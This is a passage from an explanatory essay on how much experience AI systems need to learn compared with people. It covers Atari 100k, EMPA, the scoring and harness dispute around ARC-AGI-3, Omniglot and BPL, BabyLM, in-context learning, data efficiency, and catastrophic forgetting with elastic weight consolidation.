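In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat a professional player's benchmark scores on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It needed nearly 80 billion frames of experience, or about 40 years of play at normal speed.

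Other researchers tried to make networks learn faster. Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced a test in 2019, now called Atari 100k, that allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this comes to a little under two hours of play, about what the professional had. Scores use the same scale as the original test of the DQN, with random play at 0% and the professional at 100%. Three programs show how quickly they rose:

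| Program | Median score over 26 games | Points on Frostbite |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 14% | 255 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 109% | 296 |
| BBF (2023) | 92% | 2,385 |
| Professional | 100% | 4,335 |

SimPLe learned to predict the next frames of a game and practised on those predicted frames, much as Dreamer did later. EfficientZero was a version of MuZero altered to learn more from each frame. BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", returned to the model-free approach of the DQN, but with a larger network that trained many more times on each stored experience.

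EfficientZero's median is a strong result. The system started with no knowledge of games, objects or how to see, yet it matched the professional's score on a typical game after the same amount of play. This shows that networks do not always need hundreds of hours of play to learn a game.

These results do not show that the programs learned as people do. On Frostbite, EfficientZero did hardly better than SimPLe, and BBF got only slightly more than halfway from random play to the professional's score. Kaiser's team chose the 26 games partly because existing methods could make progress on them, so Montezuma's Revenge is not among them. A program can also have a high median score while failing on nearly half the games. And each network was trained only to score points in a single game, so it was no better prepared than the DQN to follow an instruction to beat a friend by only a little.

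### A program that looks for the rules

EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent, took the route that Lake's team had recommended. Pedro Tsividis built it with colleagues who included Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, another of the 2016 paper's authors, and they described it in 2021. EMPA assumes from the start that a game contains objects of various kinds, that some of them may be agents with goals, and that things happen when objects touch. It then does three jobs:

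1. **Model.** It keeps a set of possible rules, written as a short program, such as "touching a blue square destroys it" or "red squares chase the player". After each event, it gives more weight to the rules that would have predicted what happened.
2. **Explore.** It seeks out contacts whose results it doesn't yet know, so it might walk up to a yellow square just to find out what yellow squares do.
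3. **Plan.** It runs its rules forward as a simulation and looks for actions that lead to a win.

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 simple Atari-style games and compared it with people playing them. EMPA learned new games within minutes of play, about as efficiently as the people did, and applied what it had learned to new levels. Standard deep-learning methods needed far more experience. EMPA's exploration also resembled people's in some detail.

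But EMPA had a large head start. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to find them in a picture. Its designers also gave it essentially the same language for describing rules that the 90 games were written in, so the correct rules were always among the possibilities it considered. Real Atari games have scrolling screens and odd special cases that don't fit such a language as well. EMPA is good evidence that knowledge of objects and agents is enough for fast learning in games that suit that knowledge, but it doesn't show how a machine could get the knowledge without being given it.

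### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests fast learning on games that are new to both people and machines. The two earlier versions used static puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for the Foundation's annual competition.

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A model is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, and it receives the grid as text. It has to find out what the keys do, which objects matter and what counts as winning, then apply what it has learned in later levels that combine the earlier rules.

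The designers tried to remove the kinds of cues that helped Dubey's players. The games contain no letters, numbers, flowers or keys, and green never means "go". They do assume basic ideas about objects, shapes, gravity and agents, which the Foundation considers core knowledge. To exclude games that a player could win by luck, the designers required that random play succeed at most once in 10,000 tries on every level except the easy first one.

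The human testers were members of the public who came to a centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Across 414 candidate games, 486 people made 2,893 attempts. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes.

### How the score works

The measure is the number of moves a player new to the game needs to complete each level, compared with a human baseline for that level. The Foundation sets the baseline at the median number of moves among the people who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, the Foundation uses the higher of the two middle values, so the baseline is the third-lowest number of moves with either four or five finishers.

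The baseline was originally the second-best player. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this made luck too important, because in at least one level players had to choose a route early without knowing which was shorter.

Let $h$ be the human baseline for a level and $a$ the number of moves the AI took. The ARC Prize Foundation defines the level score as

$$s=\left(\min\{h/a,\ 1.15\}\right)^2$$

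A level the AI doesn't complete scores 0. Squaring makes wasted moves expensive, so an AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. If the AI completes the first $k$ of a game's $n$ levels, and its level scores are $s_1$ to $s_n$, its score for the whole game is

$$E=\frac{\min\{1+2+\dots+k,\ \ s_1+2s_2+\dots+ns_n\}}{1+2+\dots+n}$$

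The multipliers make the fifth level count five times as much as the first. The first sum inside the brackets is a ceiling that stops an AI from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The final score is the average of $E$ over all the games.

Suppose an AI plays a game with five levels and gets stuck on the last.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's moves | Level score |
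|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (the cap) |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0 |

The weighted total is $1.15+2+0.75+2.56=6.46$. Dividing by 15, the sum of the weights, gives 43%. This is below the ceiling for completing four levels, which is $10/15$, or 67%, so the ceiling has no effect. The cap on a level score is 1.15 in the paper's text, but the equation squares it, which would allow a score of 1.32. The table uses 1.15, and the equation as printed would give 44%.

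To save money, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many moves on a level as a human. A model that slow would score only 4% on the level anyway.

### What 100% means for people

The Foundation's figure of 100% for people is higher than a typical person's score. In ARC Prize's published figures for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

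The forum post *momom2's shortform* called the contrast between people's 100% and AI's 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to get the result. The complaint has some merit, because the Foundation kept only games that at least two people had finished, which guaranteed the 100%. Using 48% as the human figure would have narrowed the gap, but that was still far above what any AI model scored that spring.

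### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When the test came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of four leading models. In a five-level game, a model that completed only the easy first level at human speed would earn nearly 7%, so these models were not just slow but mostly failing to complete even the first level.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
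| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Karten reports the June figure in *Continual Harness*, and Faisal reports the December figures. All these figures are for the private games used to test commercial models.

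ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The median includes only people who finished the level, so on those levels Astra did better than most of the people who succeeded, as well as everyone who got stuck. As it played, it wrote down the rules it had found in a compact shorthand. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3 (TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026)).

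Scores rose similarly in the annual competition, where entries run offline on limited hardware. The winning entry in a 2025 preview with a handful of games scored 12.58%, using a small network that learned which actions changed the screen. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won in 2026 with 72.56%, though the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

Frieder describes another entry, which tested ideas about the rules by trying a few moves at a time. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, and reread them when its working memory filled up. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with a single graphics card. Nobody trained the network on the test games, so everything it learned about a game was in its notes and its input. The DQN, by contrast, learned a game only by changing its connections over millions of frames.

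### The dispute over memory

The two columns of scores are the outcome of an argument about harnesses, the software around a model. The ARC Prize Foundation wanted to test models with as little help as possible, because a clever harness may contain its designer's understanding of the games. It had good evidence for this concern. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but stayed at 0% on a third of a different kind, bp35. (Only two of fourteen people had finished bp35, so it is a hard case.)

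OpenAI researchers concluded that much of the confusion of their newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from the harness, although the poor early scores had seemed to show weak reasoning. They were following up on the Foundation's review of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which found three recurring types of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

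OpenAI's models reason privately before they act. The official harness deleted that reasoning after every move, so the model still had its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and the system summarised the record when it grew too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

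The ARC Prize Foundation now reports results with both a standard harness and a "Provider Adapter". The standard harness is minimal and the same for every developer, and it lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. A Provider Adapter lets a developer use its own general memory features. Chollet's rule, as quoted by the website Noqta, allows settings that are available to all of a developer's customers but not harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark".

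In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) objected to the many reports that compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the memory settings. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Constantin also pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% with the memory settings and its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than on the standard harness at maximum effort.

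That last result is strong evidence that memory limited the model more than reasoning did. But the headline claim overstates the harness's role by crediting it, and not the model, for the score. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of memory in July, and it reached only 38.3%. That was on a different set of games, but the settings clearly weren't enough by themselves.

The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The memory settings are fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago, while the standard harness erases a model's thoughts after every turn and leaves only its notes. The settings also contain no information about the games. Some models now do well even without them, including Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 81.2%.

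Scores from other harnesses are harder to accept as a measure of the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened, and use it to plan, much as EMPA did. Their 99% was on the public games, and whenever a game scored below 80, they ran it again with a stronger model and kept the better score, whereas the human testers had only one attempt.

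### What the move count leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 counts moves from when the player first sees the game and leaves out anything a model or person learned earlier. GPT-6 Astra was trained on vast amounts of human writing, including a great deal about games, so its success is very different from that of EfficientZero, which started with no prior training. Astra's result shows that a trained model can learn a new game in as few moves as a person, but it can't show that the model needs as little experience overall, including training, as a person gets in a lifetime.

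Practice on similar games would be a more specific advantage. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that models had this kind of practice on its earlier puzzles. It tries to exclude systems prepared this way, but it can't inspect a company's training data. The scores alone don't show whether an increase from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September reflects better general ability, relevant practice or both.

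Games released after a model was trained offer a partial test of how quickly it can learn. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the first Slay the Spire had been popular for years, so the model would have known a lot about how such a game works, as human players of the sequel often do.

The move count also excludes thinking, because only actions that affect the game are moves. A model can write pages of reasoning before each move without lowering its score, but that reasoning costs money. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on Astra's 99.9% run, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost around $15 a game, based on about nine games per session, plus the $5 bonus for finishing. By that measure, the model was roughly twenty times as expensive, although the price of running models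 has been falling quickly.

ARC-AGI-3 also lacks the time pressure of the original Frostbite challenge. It pauses while the player thinks, because the designers wanted to test reasoning without testing reflexes. In Frostbite, the floes keep drifting and the clock keeps running, so Ullman and Tenenbaum had to learn the rules and the timing of the jumps together, which they did in under 20 minutes. High scores in games that pause are weak evidence that a language model could learn Frostbite that quickly at full speed.

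## How much data does AI need to learn a concept or a language?

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* proposes a second task for machines alongside Frostbite, called the Characters Challenge. People who see one letter from an unfamiliar alphabet can usually recognise another copy of it, write it themselves, identify its strokes, and invent new letters that fit the same alphabet. The challenge is to build a single program that can do all four.

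The letters come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. It includes 20 drawings of each character and records how the pen moved. Handwriting is simple enough for a machine to detect most of what a person sees in it, so the comparison is fairer than it would be with photographs.

### A letter as a set of pen movements

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), had already described a program for these tasks, called Bayesian program learning (BPL). It treats a letter as a short set of instructions for moving a pen. BPL first studies 30 alphabets, including the recorded pen movements, to learn how many strokes letters tend to have, which small movements are common and how strokes usually join. It can then make up a letter and write it:

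1. It chooses how many strokes the letter has and how many small movements go into each.
2. It builds each stroke from a library of movements, where each choice affects what is likely to come next.
3. It decides where each stroke begins: at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or on its own.
4. It writes the letter with slight changes in shape, size and position, as a human hand would.
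5. It turns the path of the pen into black and white pixels.

The first three steps define the letter, $\psi$. The fourth produces one written copy, $\theta$, and the fifth an image, $I$. To learn a new letter, BPL starts from the image and searches for the instructions that probably produced it:

$$P(\psi,\theta\mid I)\ \propto\ P(I\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid\psi)\,P(\psi)$$

The last term is the prior, which is the probability BPL assigns to those instructions before it processes the image. For example, a plus sign could be drawn with two long strokes that cross or four short strokes that meet in the middle. If the two-stroke version were 40 times as common in the alphabets BPL was trained on, and both versions fitted the ink equally well, BPL would rate the two-stroke version 40 times as probable.

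To recognise the letter among 20 candidates, BPL adjusts its best sets of instructions to fit each candidate and picks the candidate they fit best. To write another copy, it repeats the last two steps. To create a related letter, it reuses strokes from the examples.

With 20 candidates, all from the same alphabet, random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The table also includes a type of network that Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum retrained on the original task in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019).

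| Error rate | After studying 30 alphabets | After studying 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Siamese network (with altered copies as extra training) | 8.0% | – |
| Ordinary image network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |

The columns don't apply to people, who brought whatever experience they already had. They also answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so they could probably do better than a 4.5% error rate.

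In the creative tasks, judges tried to tell BPL's drawings from people's. They were right 52% of the time for new copies of a letter and 49% for newly invented letters in a given alphabet, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They did a little better, at 59%, when they watched videos of the strokes being drawn.

BPL needed so little data because its designers built in the assumption that letters are made of strokes. When they limited it to one stroke per letter, its error rate rose to 14.0%. This is good evidence that the right assumptions can replace a lot of training, as Lake's side of the debate had argued. But assumptions about strokes would be useless for learning what a scooter is.

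### What became of the challenge

Many researchers took up Omniglot, but most worked only on recognition and made the task easier. They often drew the candidate letters from different alphabets, and they created more training letters by rotating existing ones. The prototypical network had an error rate of only 4.0% under those conditions. Lake and colleagues reported in 2019 that nobody had tried all the tasks with one new program, and that inventing letters for a given alphabet was still a wide-open problem for neural networks.

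AI solved the recognition task first. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) describes a network that compares two images part by part. It made no errors on the original version of the task and didn't need artificially expanded training data. On the drawing tasks, *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) reports that judges could hardly tell characters drawn by its program from those drawn by people. That program wasn't trained on other alphabets beforehand, though its recognition was good but not excellent.

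These are specialised programs. There seems to be no published test of a late-2026 multimodal model (one that handles both images and text) on all four tasks. The nearest evidence comes from related experiments, mostly with older models.

To test recognition, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models two Omniglot images and asked whether the characters were the same. GPT-5.2 was right 99% of the time when the images were identical or showed completely different characters of the same size. When one image was smaller, the model's accuracy was only 80%, compared with 99% for printed Latin letters. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well. The researchers didn't test people, and they shrank some characters to a tenth of their size, so people might have made mistakes too.

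Part of the models' difficulty was in interpreting the question. When asked whether one image was a rotated version of another, GPT-5.2 recognised 34% of the true matches in Malayalam script. After seeing two worked examples, it recognised 85%, and its false alarms barely increased.

Models did much worse at splitting characters into strokes. Luo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Stroke-Level Structural Analysis of Hieroglyphic Scripts without Language-Specific Priors*, asked models for the coordinates of the lines in Chinese and Japanese characters. GPT-5's valid lines covered 3% of the ink and Claude Sonnet 4's covered 9%, compared with 63% for a much smaller model trained for the task. The scoring was strict, since a line counted only if it stayed on the ink from end to end. A person who could see the strokes clearly might also fail if they had to type coordinates instead of drawing.

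A small network called PenGPT can continue in a stranger's handwriting after reading one to three of their words. Greydanus (2026), in *PenGPT*, tested whether the network had picked up the style by having it rank 16 possible writers, and it ranked the true writer first 68% of the time. It had trained on nearly 500,000 words by other people, and it was learning a new style for familiar letters, which is easier than learning a new letter. There is least evidence on whether AI can invent letters to suit an alphabet.

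### Which part of the picture does the word mean?

Learning a word from one example is also hard because the example fits many meanings. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "animal" or "white".

Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, turned this into a test. A model is given one picture from a new category and a few from outside it, then has to sort further pictures. Suppose the example is a cat-shaped animal with an odd texture and a striking pattern. If the pictures outside the category share the texture and the pattern, the shape must define the category.

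| Average of accuracy on members and non-members | No hints | Told that shape, texture or pattern decides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 71% | 89% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75% | 90% |

Guessing would give 50%. Ogata and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to work out which possibilities to consider. That is probably right, but without the hint the task is ambiguous, because the pictures don't rule out that the new category requires both the cat shape and the texture. People might make the same mistake, but the study has no human scores.

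In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested both people and AI models. They gave an object a made-up name, altered it step by step, and asked whether the name still applied. Changes in shape affected both groups' answers more than changes in texture, but the models kept using the name for objects that people rejected. The models also tended to ignore a new name for something familiar, such as a chair. They included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old.

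### A child's words and a model's tokens

Language allows a more direct comparison of quantities. BabyLM's organisers, whose competition is described below, used recordings of families to estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. That comes to 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12, which they rounded up to 100 million.

The leading American companies no longer publish how much text they use, but Alibaba said it trained Qwen3, a 2025 model, on about 36 trillion tokens. If a token is worth three quarters of a word, a common rule of thumb for English, the ratio is

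$$\frac{36\times10^{12}\times0.75}{100\times10^{6}}=270{,}000$$

A child who heard 7 million words a year would need almost four million years to hear as many words as the model was trained on. A five-year-old already speaks fluently after hearing 10 to 35 million words, and the model's training data is about 770,000 to 2.7 million times that amount.

The figures are rough because the rule of thumb is imprecise for Qwen3's text, which covers 119 languages and includes a lot of computer code. The model also learned far more than a child knows, including university mathematics. The ratio therefore compares what each learner received, and a model may need much less than Qwen3 received to learn one language.

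### BabyLM: training on a child's share

Researchers started the BabyLM Challenge in 2023 to find out how much a model can learn from an amount of language closer to what a child encounters. Entrants to its main tracks train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, some of them from transcribed speech. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the usual rules allow ten passes through the text and unlimited computing power.

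BabyLM's main grammar test, BLiMP, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 50%, and individual people agree with the answer key about 89% of the time. The winner of the 2024 competition, GPT-BERT, scored about 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Wilcox (2025) reviewed the first competition and concluded that models can learn robust grammatical rules from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet in the way children plausibly do.

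The 2026 competition has a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in early May was 80.75%, lower than GPT-BERT's. The model in *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) led the multilingual track when it was submitted. It beat its baseline by 11 points, partly because a large language model had summarised and translated the English text. This makes the comparison with a child harder, because the large language model had already learned from far more than 100 million words.

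Language models' knowledge of the world lags well behind their grammar. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), models trained on 10 million words of the new BabyLM text scored 69% to 70% on BLiMP, a grammar test. They scored only 50% to 51% on EWoK, a test of basic facts about objects, space and people on which guessing would score 50%. Models trained on an encyclopaedia instead did 7 to 8 points worse on BLiMP but 17 to 22 points better at tracking changes to the things described in a passage.

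So the ratio of 270,000 greatly overstates how much text a model needs to learn grammar. A model can get most of the way to human scores on BLiMP with only as many words as a child hears in a few years, if it is trained on them repeatedly. But BLiMP only tests whether a model can choose the better of two sentences, and a five-year-old can do much more than that with language.

### Sixty-one hours from one child's point of view

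Children usually hear words while they can see what people are talking about. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and two colleagues reported in *Science* on a network that learned from the recordings of one child, who wore a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video they used, about 1% of the child's waking life, provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

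One part of the system turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the words spoken around that moment. Training made the two lists more alike when they came from the same moment and less alike when they didn't. If "ball" is often spoken when a ball is in view, the word and images of balls end up with similar numbers.

The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames from the child's recordings. It chose the right frame about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, got 67%. When the researchers trained their network on mismatched words and frames, it did barely better than guessing, so the original had learned from which words and sights went together.

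This shows that a network can learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, without built-in knowledge of objects or of other people's intentions. It doesn't show that children learn this way. The network received written words, so it didn't have to pick them out of speech, and it was trained on the same footage many times. It also recognised only about 35% of objects in clean photographs that didn't resemble the child's surroundings, whereas toddlers readily apply a word to new examples.

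### Do sight, teaching and evolution make up the difference?

Counting words leaves out nearly everything else a child experiences. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, which he put at 50 times the amount of text used to train the largest language models.

By that measure the child has had more data than the machine. But successive moments of vision are mostly alike, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. Blind children also learn to talk at broadly similar ages to sighted children, so vision can't be making up for trillions of missing words. Machines have gained little from images in this setting so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the organisers released a dataset of text and images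 that year, and that no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models. Vision is more likely to explain why children know so much about objects that BabyLM models don't.

Teaching may also help, since parents name things and respond to what a child says, but direct teaching doesn't seem to be essential. Marisa Casillas and colleagues recorded young children in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico, where people spoke directly to them for less than four minutes an hour. The children still reached the early milestones of speech at about the usual ages. It is harder to judge how much children gain by acting, such as by choosing what to pick up or ask about, because nobody can raise a child who never makes such choices.

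Another argument is that comparing a newborn with an untrained network is misleading, because evolution acted as training before birth, shaping the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. Something like this must be true, since a kitten raised in the same home as a child doesn't learn to talk.

But evolution can't have handed down anything like a language model's knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, which would fit into less than a gigabyte, and that includes the instructions for the entire body. The largest Qwen3 model takes up several hundred times as much space. Our ancestors also couldn't have evolved to recognise written letters, which are only about 5,000 years old. Evolution could, however, pass on a good way of learning. BPL shows how valuable that can be, because a few assumptions about pens and strokes let it make fewer errors after studying 5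 alphabets than the networks of 2015 made after studying 30.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A trained language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. It answers Marcus's complaint about the "schmister", because current language models can use a newly defined word straight away.

In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, but it did less well in the other direction. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated examples rather than the book's explanations of grammar.

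As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model learns Kalamang quickly only because of its enormous earlier training. But people also rely on earlier learning, and nobody learns Kalamang from a grammar book without already knowing a language.

The objection is strongest where quick learning fails on unfamiliar material. *KamonBench* (2026) tested models on Japanese family crests, which have their own formal descriptions. After five labelled examples, Claude Opus 4.7 described none of 20 new crests correctly and GPT-5.4 described one. Small networks trained on many crests made at most one mistake. Five examples can hardly have shown every term the models needed, so a person might have failed as well. Still, the models did far worse than their skill with familiar pictures would suggest.

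In-context learning also lasts only while the material stays in the input, so it doesn't fully replace the knowledge a person keeps after learning a language.

### Is training becoming more data-efficient?

Developers have mostly improved their models by using more data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Qwen3's 36 trillion is about 120 times as much. Developers had little reason to save data while more was easy to get, so this increase doesn't prove that training methods failed to improve.

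By one well-known estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient in their use of computing power between 2012 and 2023, but a method can save computation and still need just as much text. The size of the gain also depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for gains of less than 100-fold in small models, and found that most of the remaining gain came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computing power.

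To measure data efficiency itself, researchers ask how much data an older method would need to match a new one. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) defines the improvement of method $S_2$ over method $S_1$ as

$$\frac{D(S_2)}{D(S_1)}$$

where $D(S)$ is the number of examples a fixed reference method would need to predict text as well as $S$ does. If the reference method needs 200 million tokens to match the old method and a billion to match the new one, the new method is five times as data-efficient.

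Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford obtained almost exactly that improvement in 2025. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens but assumed unlimited computing power. They used larger models, went over the text many times, applied much stronger safeguards against memorising it, and combined the predictions of several models. They estimated that, with enough computation, this approach would match a standard method given 5.17 times as much data. A single smaller model trained to imitate the combined ones kept 83% of the benefit of combining them.

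If a fivefold saving carried over to the largest models, which nobody has shown, it would reduce the ratio of 270,000 to about 52,000. The result suggests that some of the gap exists because developers have chosen to use more data rather than more computation. That choice may change, because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of human writing.

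## Can AI keep learning after it has been trained?

A model that has just used a grammar book to translate Kalamang will need the book again in the next conversation, because its weights (the strengths of its connections) haven't changed. Developers usually stop changing the weights before they release a model, partly because further training on new material tends to damage what the model has already learned.

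### How a second task erases the first

Consider a tiny network with two inputs and two weights, whose answer is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. In task A, the inputs are always 1 and 0, and the right answer is 2. Training sets $w_1$ to 2 and leaves $w_2$ at 0, because the second input is 0 and $w_2$ has no effect on the answer. In task B, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 6, so the weights have to add up to 6. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so training raises each by 2, to 4 and 2. The network now gets task B right, but its answer to task A has changed from 2 to 4.

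Weights of 2 and 4 would have solved both tasks. Training on task B didn't find them because its examples don't show that task A was already using the first weight. This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) saw it on a larger scale when they trained a DQN on ten Atari games in turn. With ordinary training, the network never learned to play more than one.

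### Fast storage and slow consolidation

People forget things too, but learning to drive doesn't make anyone forget how to swim. Hassabis and colleagues describe one explanation, the theory of complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores a new event after a single exposure, and replay during sleep and rest gradually passes it on to the cortex. Because replay mixes new events with old ones, the cortex can learn from the latest experience without losing what it learned before.

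Experience replay does something similar for a network. If training alternates between stored examples of task A and new examples of task B, the tiny network does reach weights of 2 and 4. But Kirkpatrick's team considered replay impractical for many tasks, because the store of examples must grow with each one.

Their own method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), copies another feature of the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow larger and stay that way while it learns other things. If researchers selectively shrink those connections, the mouse loses the skill. EWC likewise protects the weights that mattered for the old task, by training the network on task B to minimise

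$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_B(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

- $\mathcal L_B(\theta)$ is the network's error on task B with weights $\theta$.
- $\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}$ is how far weight $i$ has moved from its value at the end of task A.
- $F_i$, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how much that movement would harm task A.
- $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

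Each weight is in effect on a spring, and the important weights have stiffer springs. In the tiny network, $F_2$ is zero because the second weight had no effect on task A, so that weight can move freely to 4 while the first stays at 2. If both springs had the same moderate stiffness ($\lambda F_i=2$), the weights would end at about 3.3 and 1.3, and the network would get both tasks wrong.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different way. Holding every weight equally close to its old value left too little freedom to learn the second task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which holds the weights most important to earlier tasks more firmly, let the network learn the second task without losing the first. On Atari, EWC let one network learn several of the ten games, all of which a deep Q-network could already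 master separately. The network also had a few weights reserved for each game and a module that identified which game was being played. EWC depends on identifying when one task ends and another begins, and ordinary work seldom has such clear boundaries.

### How deployed models get by with fixed weights

Companies that sell AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, mostly avoid the problem by storing experience outside the weights.

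| Method | What it carries forward | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Long input: the model rereads the full record | Exact details, including ones that seemed unimportant | Space runs out, and each rereading costs money |
| Retrieval: software searches a store and adds the best matches to the input | A few passages from a store of any size | The search may miss the right passage |
| Notes and files: the model writes down facts, rules or working programs | Conclusions and procedures, over any number of sessions | They omit what the model didn't notice or couldn't put into words |
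| Summaries: a short version replaces a long record | The main thread of a long job | The details are gone for good |

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared such methods on six kinds of work. In one, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels, and the database changes halfway through. To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system both with and without its earlier experience and calculated its gain:

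$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. If the highest possible score is 1, a system that averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has achieved 25% of the possible improvement.

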